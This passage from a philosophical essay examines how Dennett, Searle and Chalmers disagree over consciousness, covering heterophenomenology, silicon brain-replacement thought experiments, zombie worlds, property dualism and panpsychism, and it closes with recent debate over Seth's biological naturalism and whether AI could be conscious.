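The distinction is good, and it refutes anyone who argues that feelings don't exist simply because science is objective. But Dennett did not think that science has to ignore the mind. In a passage Searle quotes, he says that we can study mental events scientifically even if they are not among the data of science. He calls this method heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience from outside.

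The method begins with recordings of everything a subject says and does in an experiment. Three stenographers transcribe the speech independently, to guard against bias. The experimenter then interprets the transcript as the statements of someone with beliefs, counting a button press as a statement if the instructions gave it a meaning. The result describes the world as it seems to the subject, and the experimenter treats it for the time being as a reader treats a novel. Readers can agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street in the stories without asking whether he existed. Scientists later look in the brain for what the subject was describing. If they find events that closely match the description, they can say that the subject was describing those events. If the match is poor, they can say that the subject was sincere but mistaken.

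In his 1995 letter, Dennett claimed that every scientist working on consciousness relies on this method, including Crick, Edelman and Rosenfield, and that they therefore have no use for Searle's first-person ontology. This doesn't follow, because scientists can use a method that leaves open whether felt pain exists without rejecting felt pain themselves. Searle answered that since the essay appeared, Crick and Edelman had confirmed his understanding of their views.

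Dennett defended heterophenomenology more fully in *Who's On First?* (2003). Some critics wanted the experiences themselves to be the data, not just people's beliefs about them. Dennett replied that if you have experiences you don't believe you have, they are as inaccessible to you as to the experimenter. If you believe you have experiences that you don't have, he argued, science has to explain the belief. He concluded that the method leaves out no subjective phenomena.

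The argument covers cases in which a person's belief about her experience doesn't match the experience. In Searle's pinch example they do match, because the reader feels a pain and believes that she feels one. Dennett thinks that when science has explained this belief, and everything else the pinch leads her to do, it will have explained the pain. Searle thinks science will still have to explain why the pinch hurts. The method can't be used to settle their disagreement, because both can accept the same transcript.

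Other critics have proposed a less neutral method. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, argues that psychologists should accept, and normally do accept, that conscious experiences are real, while checking what people report about them. Dennett challenged him and Chalmers to describe an experiment that this approach would allow and heterophenomenology would not. Chalmers conceded that both allow the same experiments and differ only in how they interpret the results. Dennett's own example shows the difference. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two line drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took increased steadily with the angle, as if they were turning an image in their heads at about 60 degrees a second. People said they were doing exactly that, but psychologists didn't take their word for it and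 have argued about it ever since. Dennett is right that the researchers were neutral about what was going on in the brain, but they may still have accepted that the subjects experienced turning something.

Dennett has a strong case that his method collects all the evidence about experience that anyone can use, but a much weaker one that nothing remains to explain once we understand the reports. He also misunderstood Searle on one point. In 1993 he wrote that Searle could not accept as an objective fact that each mind is a center of subjectivity, because this would support the third-person approach. But Searle had said in 1982 that it is "an objective fact that the world contains subjective phenomena", which his distinction between two kinds of objectivity allows him to say.

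### Locomotives, left-handers and speed

If science can study feelings, as Searle maintains, it ought to be able to find out who has them. Dennett first argued in the 1982 letters in The New York Review of Books that on Searle's view it couldn't. A computer that runs an oil refinery really controls it, rather than just simulating control, and Dennett called such abilities "control powers". He reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a computer could in principle have all the control powers of a brain and use them to run a human body. Searle held that such a body might still lack a mind if the computer did not share the brain's other causal powers. Dennett asked where the physical effects of those other powers would show up, since they could not show up in behavior, including what the person says about her feelings. If they showed up only in her consciousness, it was hard to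 see how they were physical.

Searle replied that a robot could behave like a person without having a mind, just as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance while working on different principles. This is a good answer to the charge that the idea is absurd, since the same outward performance can have different causes. But it gives us no way to detect the difference. We can tell which locomotive is steam by looking for a boiler, because we already know that a boiler is what makes it a steam engine. If we opened the robot's head and found chips instead of neurons, we still wouldn't know whether the chips cause feelings.

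In his 1995 reply, Searle says he thinks it would help to find out exactly how brain processes cause conscious states. Scientists can learn which brain processes go with reports of pain. But in people, the chemistry of those processes and their functional organization always occur together, so it's hard to see how studying people could reveal which of the two the pain depends on. A judgment about the robot requires knowing this.

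Searle considers it an obvious empirical fact that human brains produce minds. In his 1987 chapter "Fast Thinking", Dennett asks how Searle knows this about any brain but his own. Dennett suggests that left-handed people's brains might only imitate the control powers of real minds, and asking them wouldn't help, because their answers would be the same either way. This example is weaker than the robot example. Searle can reply that similar causes ordinarily have similar effects, and left-handers' brains are so similar to everyone else's that it would be strange if only one kind caused feelings. He can't use this principle to settle the question about silicon, because silicon is similar to a brain in some respects and not in others.

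In the same chapter, Dennett answers the complaint that believers in strong AI think biology doesn't matter. He argues that it may matter a great deal, because of speed. An animal that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice, however complicated its brain. He cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times as many as the parallel computers of the time. (Supercomputers reached that rate in 2008.) The real figure might be far higher if the molecules inside each neuron also process information, although another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told Dennett that their effects would spread too slowly to be useful. Dennett was prepared to bet that anything as quick-witted as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO would turn out to be controlled by an organic brain.

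On this view neurons matter because they are fast, and anything equally fast would do. Suppose two machines run the same program, but one runs it a million times slower. Dennett is willing to say that only the fast one has a mind, because only the fast one can guide a body through the world. He adds that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine. This may be reasonable for intelligence, which is partly a matter of coping with events, but it is strange for pain, because whether something hurts shouldn't depend on how fast its surroundings change. Searle would object that Dennett discusses having a mind in general and doesn't separate the two.

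### The brain that turns into silicon

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines a patient who is going blind because her brain is deteriorating. Her doctors restore her sight by putting silicon chips into her visual cortex. The deterioration continues, and the doctors keep adding chips until they have replaced her whole brain. Searle describes three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the patient experiences | What her body does |
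|---|---|---|
| Success | The same as before | Behaves normally |
| Fading | Less and less, and finally nothing | Behaves normally, but not under her control |
| Paralysis | The same as before | Less and less, until the doctors give her up for dead |

In the fading case, the patient is blind but hears her own voice report a red object in front of her. Searle concludes that the chips have copied the brain's inputs and outputs but not its power to cause consciousness. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), Dennett objects that this doesn't follow, because a new consciousness may be taking over the patient's body while hers fades. It would have her memories and skills and answer to her name, but it wouldn't be her. Searle can hardly call this impossible, since he allows in the success case that silicon could support a conscious mind. Dennett says Searle overlooks this possibility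 because he tells readers to imagine everything from the patient's point of view, and she would have no way of knowing about a second mind.

Searle could stipulate that there is no second mind, since the thought experiment is his and he needs only the possibility that behavior continues without consciousness. But the story would then illustrate his view without giving us an independent reason to believe it. Imagining the patient's experience as it fades is not the same as imagining a body that has no consciousness at all. Chalmers uses a similar replacement of neurons by chips to argue the opposite, that consciousness would survive.

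The story also makes the problem of detection harder. The success case and the fading case look exactly alike from outside. The patient would know that she was fading, but she couldn't tell anyone, because she would no longer control her voice. Neither she nor her doctors could discover whether a new mind had replaced hers. Dennett quotes Searle's assurance that the irreducibility of consciousness has "no untoward scientific consequences whatever", and he thinks it is such a consequence if nobody could ever answer a question this important. Searle can say that we can't know some facts, but that is hard to reconcile with his confidence that neurobiologists will find out which systems are conscious.

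Dennett then says that this passage and a later one in the same book "flatly contradict" each other. In the later passage, Searle suggests that consciousness evolved because it gives animals "much greater flexibility, sensitivity, and creativity" than they would have without it. If so, Dennett argues, the patient should infer that her body, which still behaves as flexibly as ever, probably has a conscious mind in charge of it.

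Consciousness might be what makes animals flexible even if some other mechanism could do the same job, just as steam once powered trains that now run on electricity. But Searle writes that consciousness gives us better powers of discrimination than unconscious mechanisms would. If that is generally true, then flexible behavior is at least some evidence of consciousness, and Searle can't also say that control powers are irrelevant to whether something has a mind. He could avoid this problem by limiting his claim about discrimination to the mechanisms that animals might have evolved.

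### What the 1995 letters answered

Dennett and Searle answered some of the charges in the letters. Dennett wrote that Searle has "a set of home truths to defend" instead of a research program, and Searle responded by describing one, although it does not help with the problem of detection. Searle had accused Dennett of hiding his real view for most of the book. Dennett called this nonsense, because near the beginning he had warned readers with a parable about a madman who says there are no animals. Searle then quoted Dennett's reply to a similar complaint from the psychologist Bruce Mangan: "Exactly! That was my strategy". Searle had described the strategy correctly, though it may have been reasonable, since readers told at the start that there are no qualia might stop reading.

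Dennett and Searle each passed over the other's best argument about whether feelings exist. In his letter, Dennett mentions neither Searle's claim that in consciousness the appearance is the reality nor his distinction between two kinds of objectivity. Searle complained about this with some justice. But Dennett had already replied to the claim about appearance in his book, by treating seeming as judging, and Searle never discusses that reply in his essay or in his answer to the letter. He repeats that the feelings are data and reminds readers of their own experiences.

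Dennett's letter also claims that Searle's first-person approach leads to "self-contradiction and paradox at every turning". Searle asked him to produce a contradiction, writing "where is it?" He took the paradoxes to be the surprising experiments in Dennett's book, and correctly pointed out that none of them shows that we lack conscious feelings, but Dennett meant paradoxes in Searle's own position. Dennett states none of these in the letter, so Searle had reason to complain that the crushing argument was "always just offstage". However, Dennett had told readers where to find the argument, giving the journal, date and page numbers of his 1993 review. Searle did look up one of Dennett's earlier criticisms, but he chose the chapter from 1987, and his reply doesn't mention the silicon chips, the second mind or the passage about evolution.

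## Chalmers and Searle on whether consciousness is physical and what produces it

Searle and Chalmers agree that pains exist. In his 1997 essay, Searle approves of how *The Conscious Mind* begins, by taking consciousness seriously and arguing that it is irreducible. They also share an argument against equating consciousness with behavior or functional organization. In another version of Searle's story about silicon chips, the resulting machine says "I find this line of poetry thrilling" while feeling nothing. Searle argues that because this story contains no contradiction, consciousness can't simply be behavior or functional organization. Chalmers extends the argument to a zombie that matches a human being molecule for molecule but isn't conscious. He takes this to show that consciousness isn't physical, a conclusion Searle rejects.

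### A world without consciousness

Both men think that molecular zombies are impossible in our world, because the laws of nature guarantee that a normally working human brain is conscious. Chalmers asks whether they are logically possible, meaning that there is no contradiction in supposing that they exist. With its assumption about the word "physical" spelled out, his argument has four steps:

1. It is logically possible for a world to have exactly the same microphysical facts and laws as ours, with the same particles, fields and forces in the same places at the same times, and to contain no consciousness.
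2. If so, those facts and laws do not by themselves settle whether anything is conscious.
3. Those facts and laws settle everything physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Many materialists reply that we can conceive of impossible things, since people who had never heard of H₂O could conceive of water as something else.

Searle made a different objection. If we may change the laws of nature, he wrote, we can imagine a world with the same microstructure as ours in which pigs fly and rocks are alive, but this doesn't show that flying and being alive aren't physical. Chalmers replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that to show flying isn't physical, one would need a world physically identical to ours in which flying is missing, so adding flying pigs proves nothing. He added that Searle's world isn't physically identical to ours, because it has a lot of extra matter hovering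 above the ground.

The point about hovering matter is the more important one. Searle could avoid the other point by imagining sparrows that can't fly instead of pigs that can, but the sparrows' particles would then have to be somewhere other than in the air. The positions of all the particles settle what is flying. Chalmers thinks physical facts settle almost everything except consciousness in this way.

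Searle accepted that flying pigs would change the distribution of matter. But he replied that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, removing it is also a physical change. So the zombie world is physically identical to ours only if consciousness isn't physical, which is what Chalmers had to prove. Searle added that the facts of nature, *including the laws*, imply that this brain is conscious just as they imply that this pig can't fly.

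In a final reply on his website, Chalmers denied that he had assumed his conclusion. His description of the zombie world covers only microphysics, so it leaves out rocks and pigs as well as consciousness. We could work out the facts about rocks and pigs from that description, but not the facts about consciousness. For those we would also need laws connecting brain processes with experience, which Chalmers calls bridging laws. He thinks that anyone who has to add such laws to those of physics already holds his view.

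Whether consciousness counts as physical depends on what "physical" means. Chalmers counts something as physical only if microphysics determines it, and with that definition his argument isn't circular. Searle counts any natural feature of a physical thing as physical, so for him consciousness would be physical even if microphysics didn't determine it. Their disagreement about the word matters less than whether microphysics does determine consciousness, and Searle conceded that it doesn't. When Chalmers asked him to imagine a world with all our physical features but no consciousness, he answered "Quite so", and insisted only that its laws would be different. But the two worlds have the same microphysical laws by stipulation, so the law that differs must be an additional one, which is what Chalmers means by a bridging law.

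### Irreducible but not dualist

Chalmers concluded that Searle, to be consistent, should be a property dualist. Searle answered this charge, which other philosophers had also made, in *Why I Am Not a Property Dualist* (2002; Portuguese translation 2014). He argues there that consciousness is causally reducible to the brain, because neurons cause all its features and it has no causal powers beyond theirs. But it isn't ontologically reducible, because a complete description of everything outsiders could observe in the brain would leave out what conscious states are like for the person who has them.

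Searle thinks property dualists mistake this for proof that consciousness is something "over and above" the brain, like frosting on a cake. In his view, consciousness is a state the brain is in. He also objects to dividing everything into the mental and the physical. He asks whether an election result in Florida or a point in a football game is mental or physical, and doesn't think the question is worth answering.

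Property dualists believe, as Searle does, that consciousness is a property of the brain, so the image of frosting, which is a separate thing, doesn't fit their view. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that the two views differ only in wording. Searle often compares consciousness with the solidity of a piston, but this comparison has the same limit as the one with water. Sepetyi explains the limit by distinguishing causing from constituting. Molecules constitute the piston's solidity, whereas on Searle's account neurons cause a pain that is distinct from them, as property dualists have always said.

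In 1992, Searle had tried to show that the irreducibility of consciousness was harmless. Scientists redefined heat as the motion of molecules and left out how heat feels, because they were interested in the cause. We could redefine pain in the same way, he wrote, but then we would leave out the part that interests us. Sosa (2001), in *Slouching Towards Dualism*, finds this surprising from Searle. We can redefine the word "consciousness", but the feelings will still be there. Sosa thinks digestion is a better test than heat, because nobody ever thought that the feeling of digesting was part of digestion. Digestion reduces completely to the processes responsible for it, but consciousness doesn't, and Sosa asks on what basis Searle calls consciousness physical.

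Searle's 2002 answer is that consciousness is a biological state of a biological organ, which Chalmers could accept. Searle can therefore consistently hold that consciousness is irreducible, natural and in the brain, but this doesn't give him an alternative to property dualism as Chalmers understands it. For that, he would have to withdraw his concession about the zombie world. He might say that microphysics does settle the facts about consciousness, and that something about our own position keeps us from seeing how. *How can Searle avoid property dualism?* offers roughly this kind of help. It points out that nobody can experience their own brain as a brain, and warns against inferring what experience is from how we know it. Such a reply would bring Searle closer to the materialists he criticizes.

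### Whether consciousness explains behavior

If microphysics determines where every particle goes, it also determines how people's hands and mouths move, so everything people do can be explained without reference to experience. Searle concluded that, on Chalmers's view, someone who thinks she pulled her hand out of the fire because it hurt is mistaken. Even her saying "I am in pain" could be explained without the pain, since her zombie twin says it for the same reasons. Chalmers's own consciousness would also do nothing to explain why he wrote a book about consciousness.

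Chalmers accepted part of this. He said that "superfluous" would have been a better word than "irrelevant", because he never denied that conscious wants can explain actions. People do drink because they are thirsty, but their drinking can be explained without mentioning that the thirst is felt. He was also neutral about whether consciousness causes anything. Physics describes physical states by their relations to one another, and experience might be what some of those states are like in themselves. If so, it would have effects.

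Searle thinks any argument implying that the feeling of thirst is unnecessary to explain drinking must have a false premise. He again compares consciousness with solidity, since an engine won't run with a piston made of butter. But he also says that consciousness has no causal powers beyond those of neurons. If so, the neurons fully explain the drinking, and his own view makes the feeling unnecessary too. Sepetyi compares this with a red-haired athlete, whose strength doesn't give red hair the power to lift weights. The objection that the feeling becomes unnecessary therefore gives no reason to prefer Searle's view to Chalmers's. It remains a difficulty for both, but especially for Chalmers, because his case for nonreductive functionalism relies on people's judgments about their own experience.

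### Replacing neurons one at a time

A property dualist could believe that only living brains are conscious, so Chalmers needs a separate argument that functional organization is enough for consciousness. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives two such arguments. He counts two systems as having the same organization only if they match in enough detail to determine how they are disposed to behave, and he usually describes the brain's organization neuron by neuron.

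Suppose a silicon system called Robot had the same organization as Chalmers but no experiences. Surgeons could then turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that takes in the same signals and sends out the same ones. His organization and behavior would stay the same, but his experience would have to disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could eliminate a whole field of experience. Chalmers says no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.

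Joe, a man halfway through the series, is at a basketball game. He exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. Where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache, Joe has a mild twinge, though he describes it in the same words. He is awake and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience hasn't faded and that Robot is conscious too, though he doesn't call this a proof. Chalmers also rejects patients who deny their own blindness as a precedent, because their way of forming beliefs is impaired and Joe's is not.

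The other argument, dancing qualia, is meant to show that Robot would have the *same* experiences. Suppose Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. If surgeons replace a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps must produce a noticeable difference in color, because ten unnoticeable steps wouldn't get from red to blue. The surgeons build the chips for that step as a backup circuit and install it in Chalmers's head with a switch. Each time they flip the switch, the apple on his desk changes color for him. But his organization stays the same, so he doesn't notice the change.

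In his reply in *The New York Review of Books*, Searle objected that the word "notice" can mean either a conscious event or the behavior and unconscious processing that go with one. If the organization doesn't change, the subject won't notice in the functional sense, but he might still notice consciously, like the patient in Searle's story who hears her own voice describe a red object while she goes blind. Searle concluded that Chalmers had assumed that conscious noticing always matches functional noticing.

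Chalmers answered that he had argued for it. The patient in Searle's story believes that she can't see, wants to cry out and is amazed, and none of this would have happened without the chips. Yet her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are having these thoughts. His story would require a very arbitrary law under which the same organization produces the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon.

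This is a serious problem for Searle's story, because he holds that neuron firings cause thoughts. If the chips cause none, we would expect the remaining neurons to cause fewer thoughts, not new and desperate ones. But the reply doesn't apply to Joe, who has no new thoughts. Searle could drop the claim about the trapped patient and say that experience fades without anyone noticing, consciously or otherwise. Chalmers can then only repeat that rational people aren't normally so wrong about their experience. But all the people he can appeal to have brains made of neurons, so they can't tell us much about what would happen with chips. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites the philosopher Ned Block for a similar complaint, that if consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, it will change as the chips go in. Seth adds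 that people don't always experience a change in their experience *as* a change.

Chalmers's view about explanation further weakens his argument. If Joe's judgments have a complete physical explanation that doesn't mention his experience, he would make the same judgments whether or not his experience faded. Only a law of nature makes his judgments match his experience. There may be such a law, but it is hard to see why it would be so surprising if it held for neurons and not for silicon.

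### Paralyzed patients

Searle also offered a counterexample from medicine. Guillain-Barré syndrome attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and some patients become completely paralyzed. Doctors may think such a patient is brain-dead when she is conscious and terrified. In his essay, Searle wrote that her functional organization is "inappropriate" but she is still conscious. Chalmers replied that this gets his claim backwards. He says that systems with the *same* organization have the same experiences, not that a system with a different organization is unconscious.

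Searle then changed the argument. He wrote that these patients behave exactly like unconscious people, and so have the same functional organization, yet are conscious. This would refute Chalmers if it were true, but the two groups share only their behavior. A paralyzed patient can hear and understand what the doctors say and try to answer. The brain processes that make this possible are part of her functional organization, and a deeply unconscious person lacks them. In his own essay, Searle defines functional organization as including the causes and effects inside the system, so he should not have equated it with behavior. His example counts against behaviorism, and Chalmers points out that cases of paralysis were one reason philosophers gave up behaviorism for functionalism.

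### Thermostats

Searle accused Chalmers of panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. In his book, Chalmers asks what about functional organization gives rise to experience, and he suggests that it might be information. He counts any physical difference that makes a difference to something else as information, so rain carries information when it changes the ground it hits. He then considers the principle that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. In a section called "What is it like to be a thermostat?", he suggests that a thermostat might have three very simple experiences, which we can think of by analogy with black, white and gray.

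Searle said that Chalmers was "explicitly committed" to panpsychism. When Chalmers wrote in a letter that he was agnostic about it, Searle called this the most astonishing thing in the letter and quoted Chalmers's section on thermostats at length, including the remark that "thermostats are really no different from brains here."

The passages mostly support Chalmers. In one that Searle quotes in his essay, Chalmers writes that *if* thermostats have experiences, then experience is probably everywhere, and that rocks and electrons have experiences if the *unrestricted* principle is correct. Chalmers also pointed to a sentence, shortly after another that Searle had quoted, where he applies the principle to "at least some" kinds of information. In the book he develops one version in which all information has an experiential side and another in which only some does, and he stays neutral between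 them. Only the unrestricted version implies panpsychism, and he says in the same chapter that the whole idea is more likely wrong than right.

Searle's mistake is understandable, because Chalmers defends panpsychism against objections and describes in some detail what a thermostat's experience might be like. Searle also had a reasonable case against panpsychism. The only systems we know to be conscious have nervous systems, and thermostats don't even share a physical structure. A strip of two metals can serve as a thermostat, and so can a person who watches a thermometer and turns the furnace on and off. Chalmers replied that we may not know that thermostats are conscious, but this doesn't show that they aren't. That is true, but it is a weak reason to stay neutral when the main argument for conscious thermostats relies on a principle that Chalmers thinks is probably false.

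### Biology or organization

Chalmers complained that Searle kept repeating a "mantra" that the brain causes consciousness. He accepted the claim, provided it didn't mean that *only* brains can cause consciousness, but he considered it a statement of the problem rather than a solution. To solve the problem, he said, we would need to know why the brain causes consciousness, which of its properties are responsible and what the laws are. Searle answered that any theory has to respect the fact that the brain causes consciousness, and that we already know something about the causes, since an anesthetic or a blow to the head makes people unconscious. These examples show that brain processes matter, but not whether their chemistry or their organization is responsible.

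Searle had asked Chalmers a similar question about how an organization described without mentioning materials could cause a feeling. Chalmers can answer only that this is a law of nature. But he says which property matters, so his theory has definite consequences for silicon brains. Searle's theory won't have such consequences until neurobiologists discover which causal powers the brain uses.

In an article that appeared online in April 2025, Seth tries to say more about what those powers might be. He goes further than Searle and holds that only living systems can be conscious, though they need not be carbon-based. He doubts that silicon could copy what neurons do. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves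 from damaging forms of oxygen. Chalmers had answered this kind of objection in 1995. If chips can't copy the organization, he argued, his principle doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't make it false.

Commentators disagree about how much Seth has shown. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to tie it to predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its own inputs. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, and *Diverse Intelligence* calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that Seth's essay "The Mythology of Conscious AI" won the 2025 Berggruen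 prize. Seth thinks AI is unlikely to become really conscious on its present course, and he cites a 2023 paper by Chalmers as one example of the widespread idea that AI may already be conscious or could become so. Chalmers's argument about neurons and chips doesn't show that today's language models are conscious, because those models don't have a brain's functional organization.
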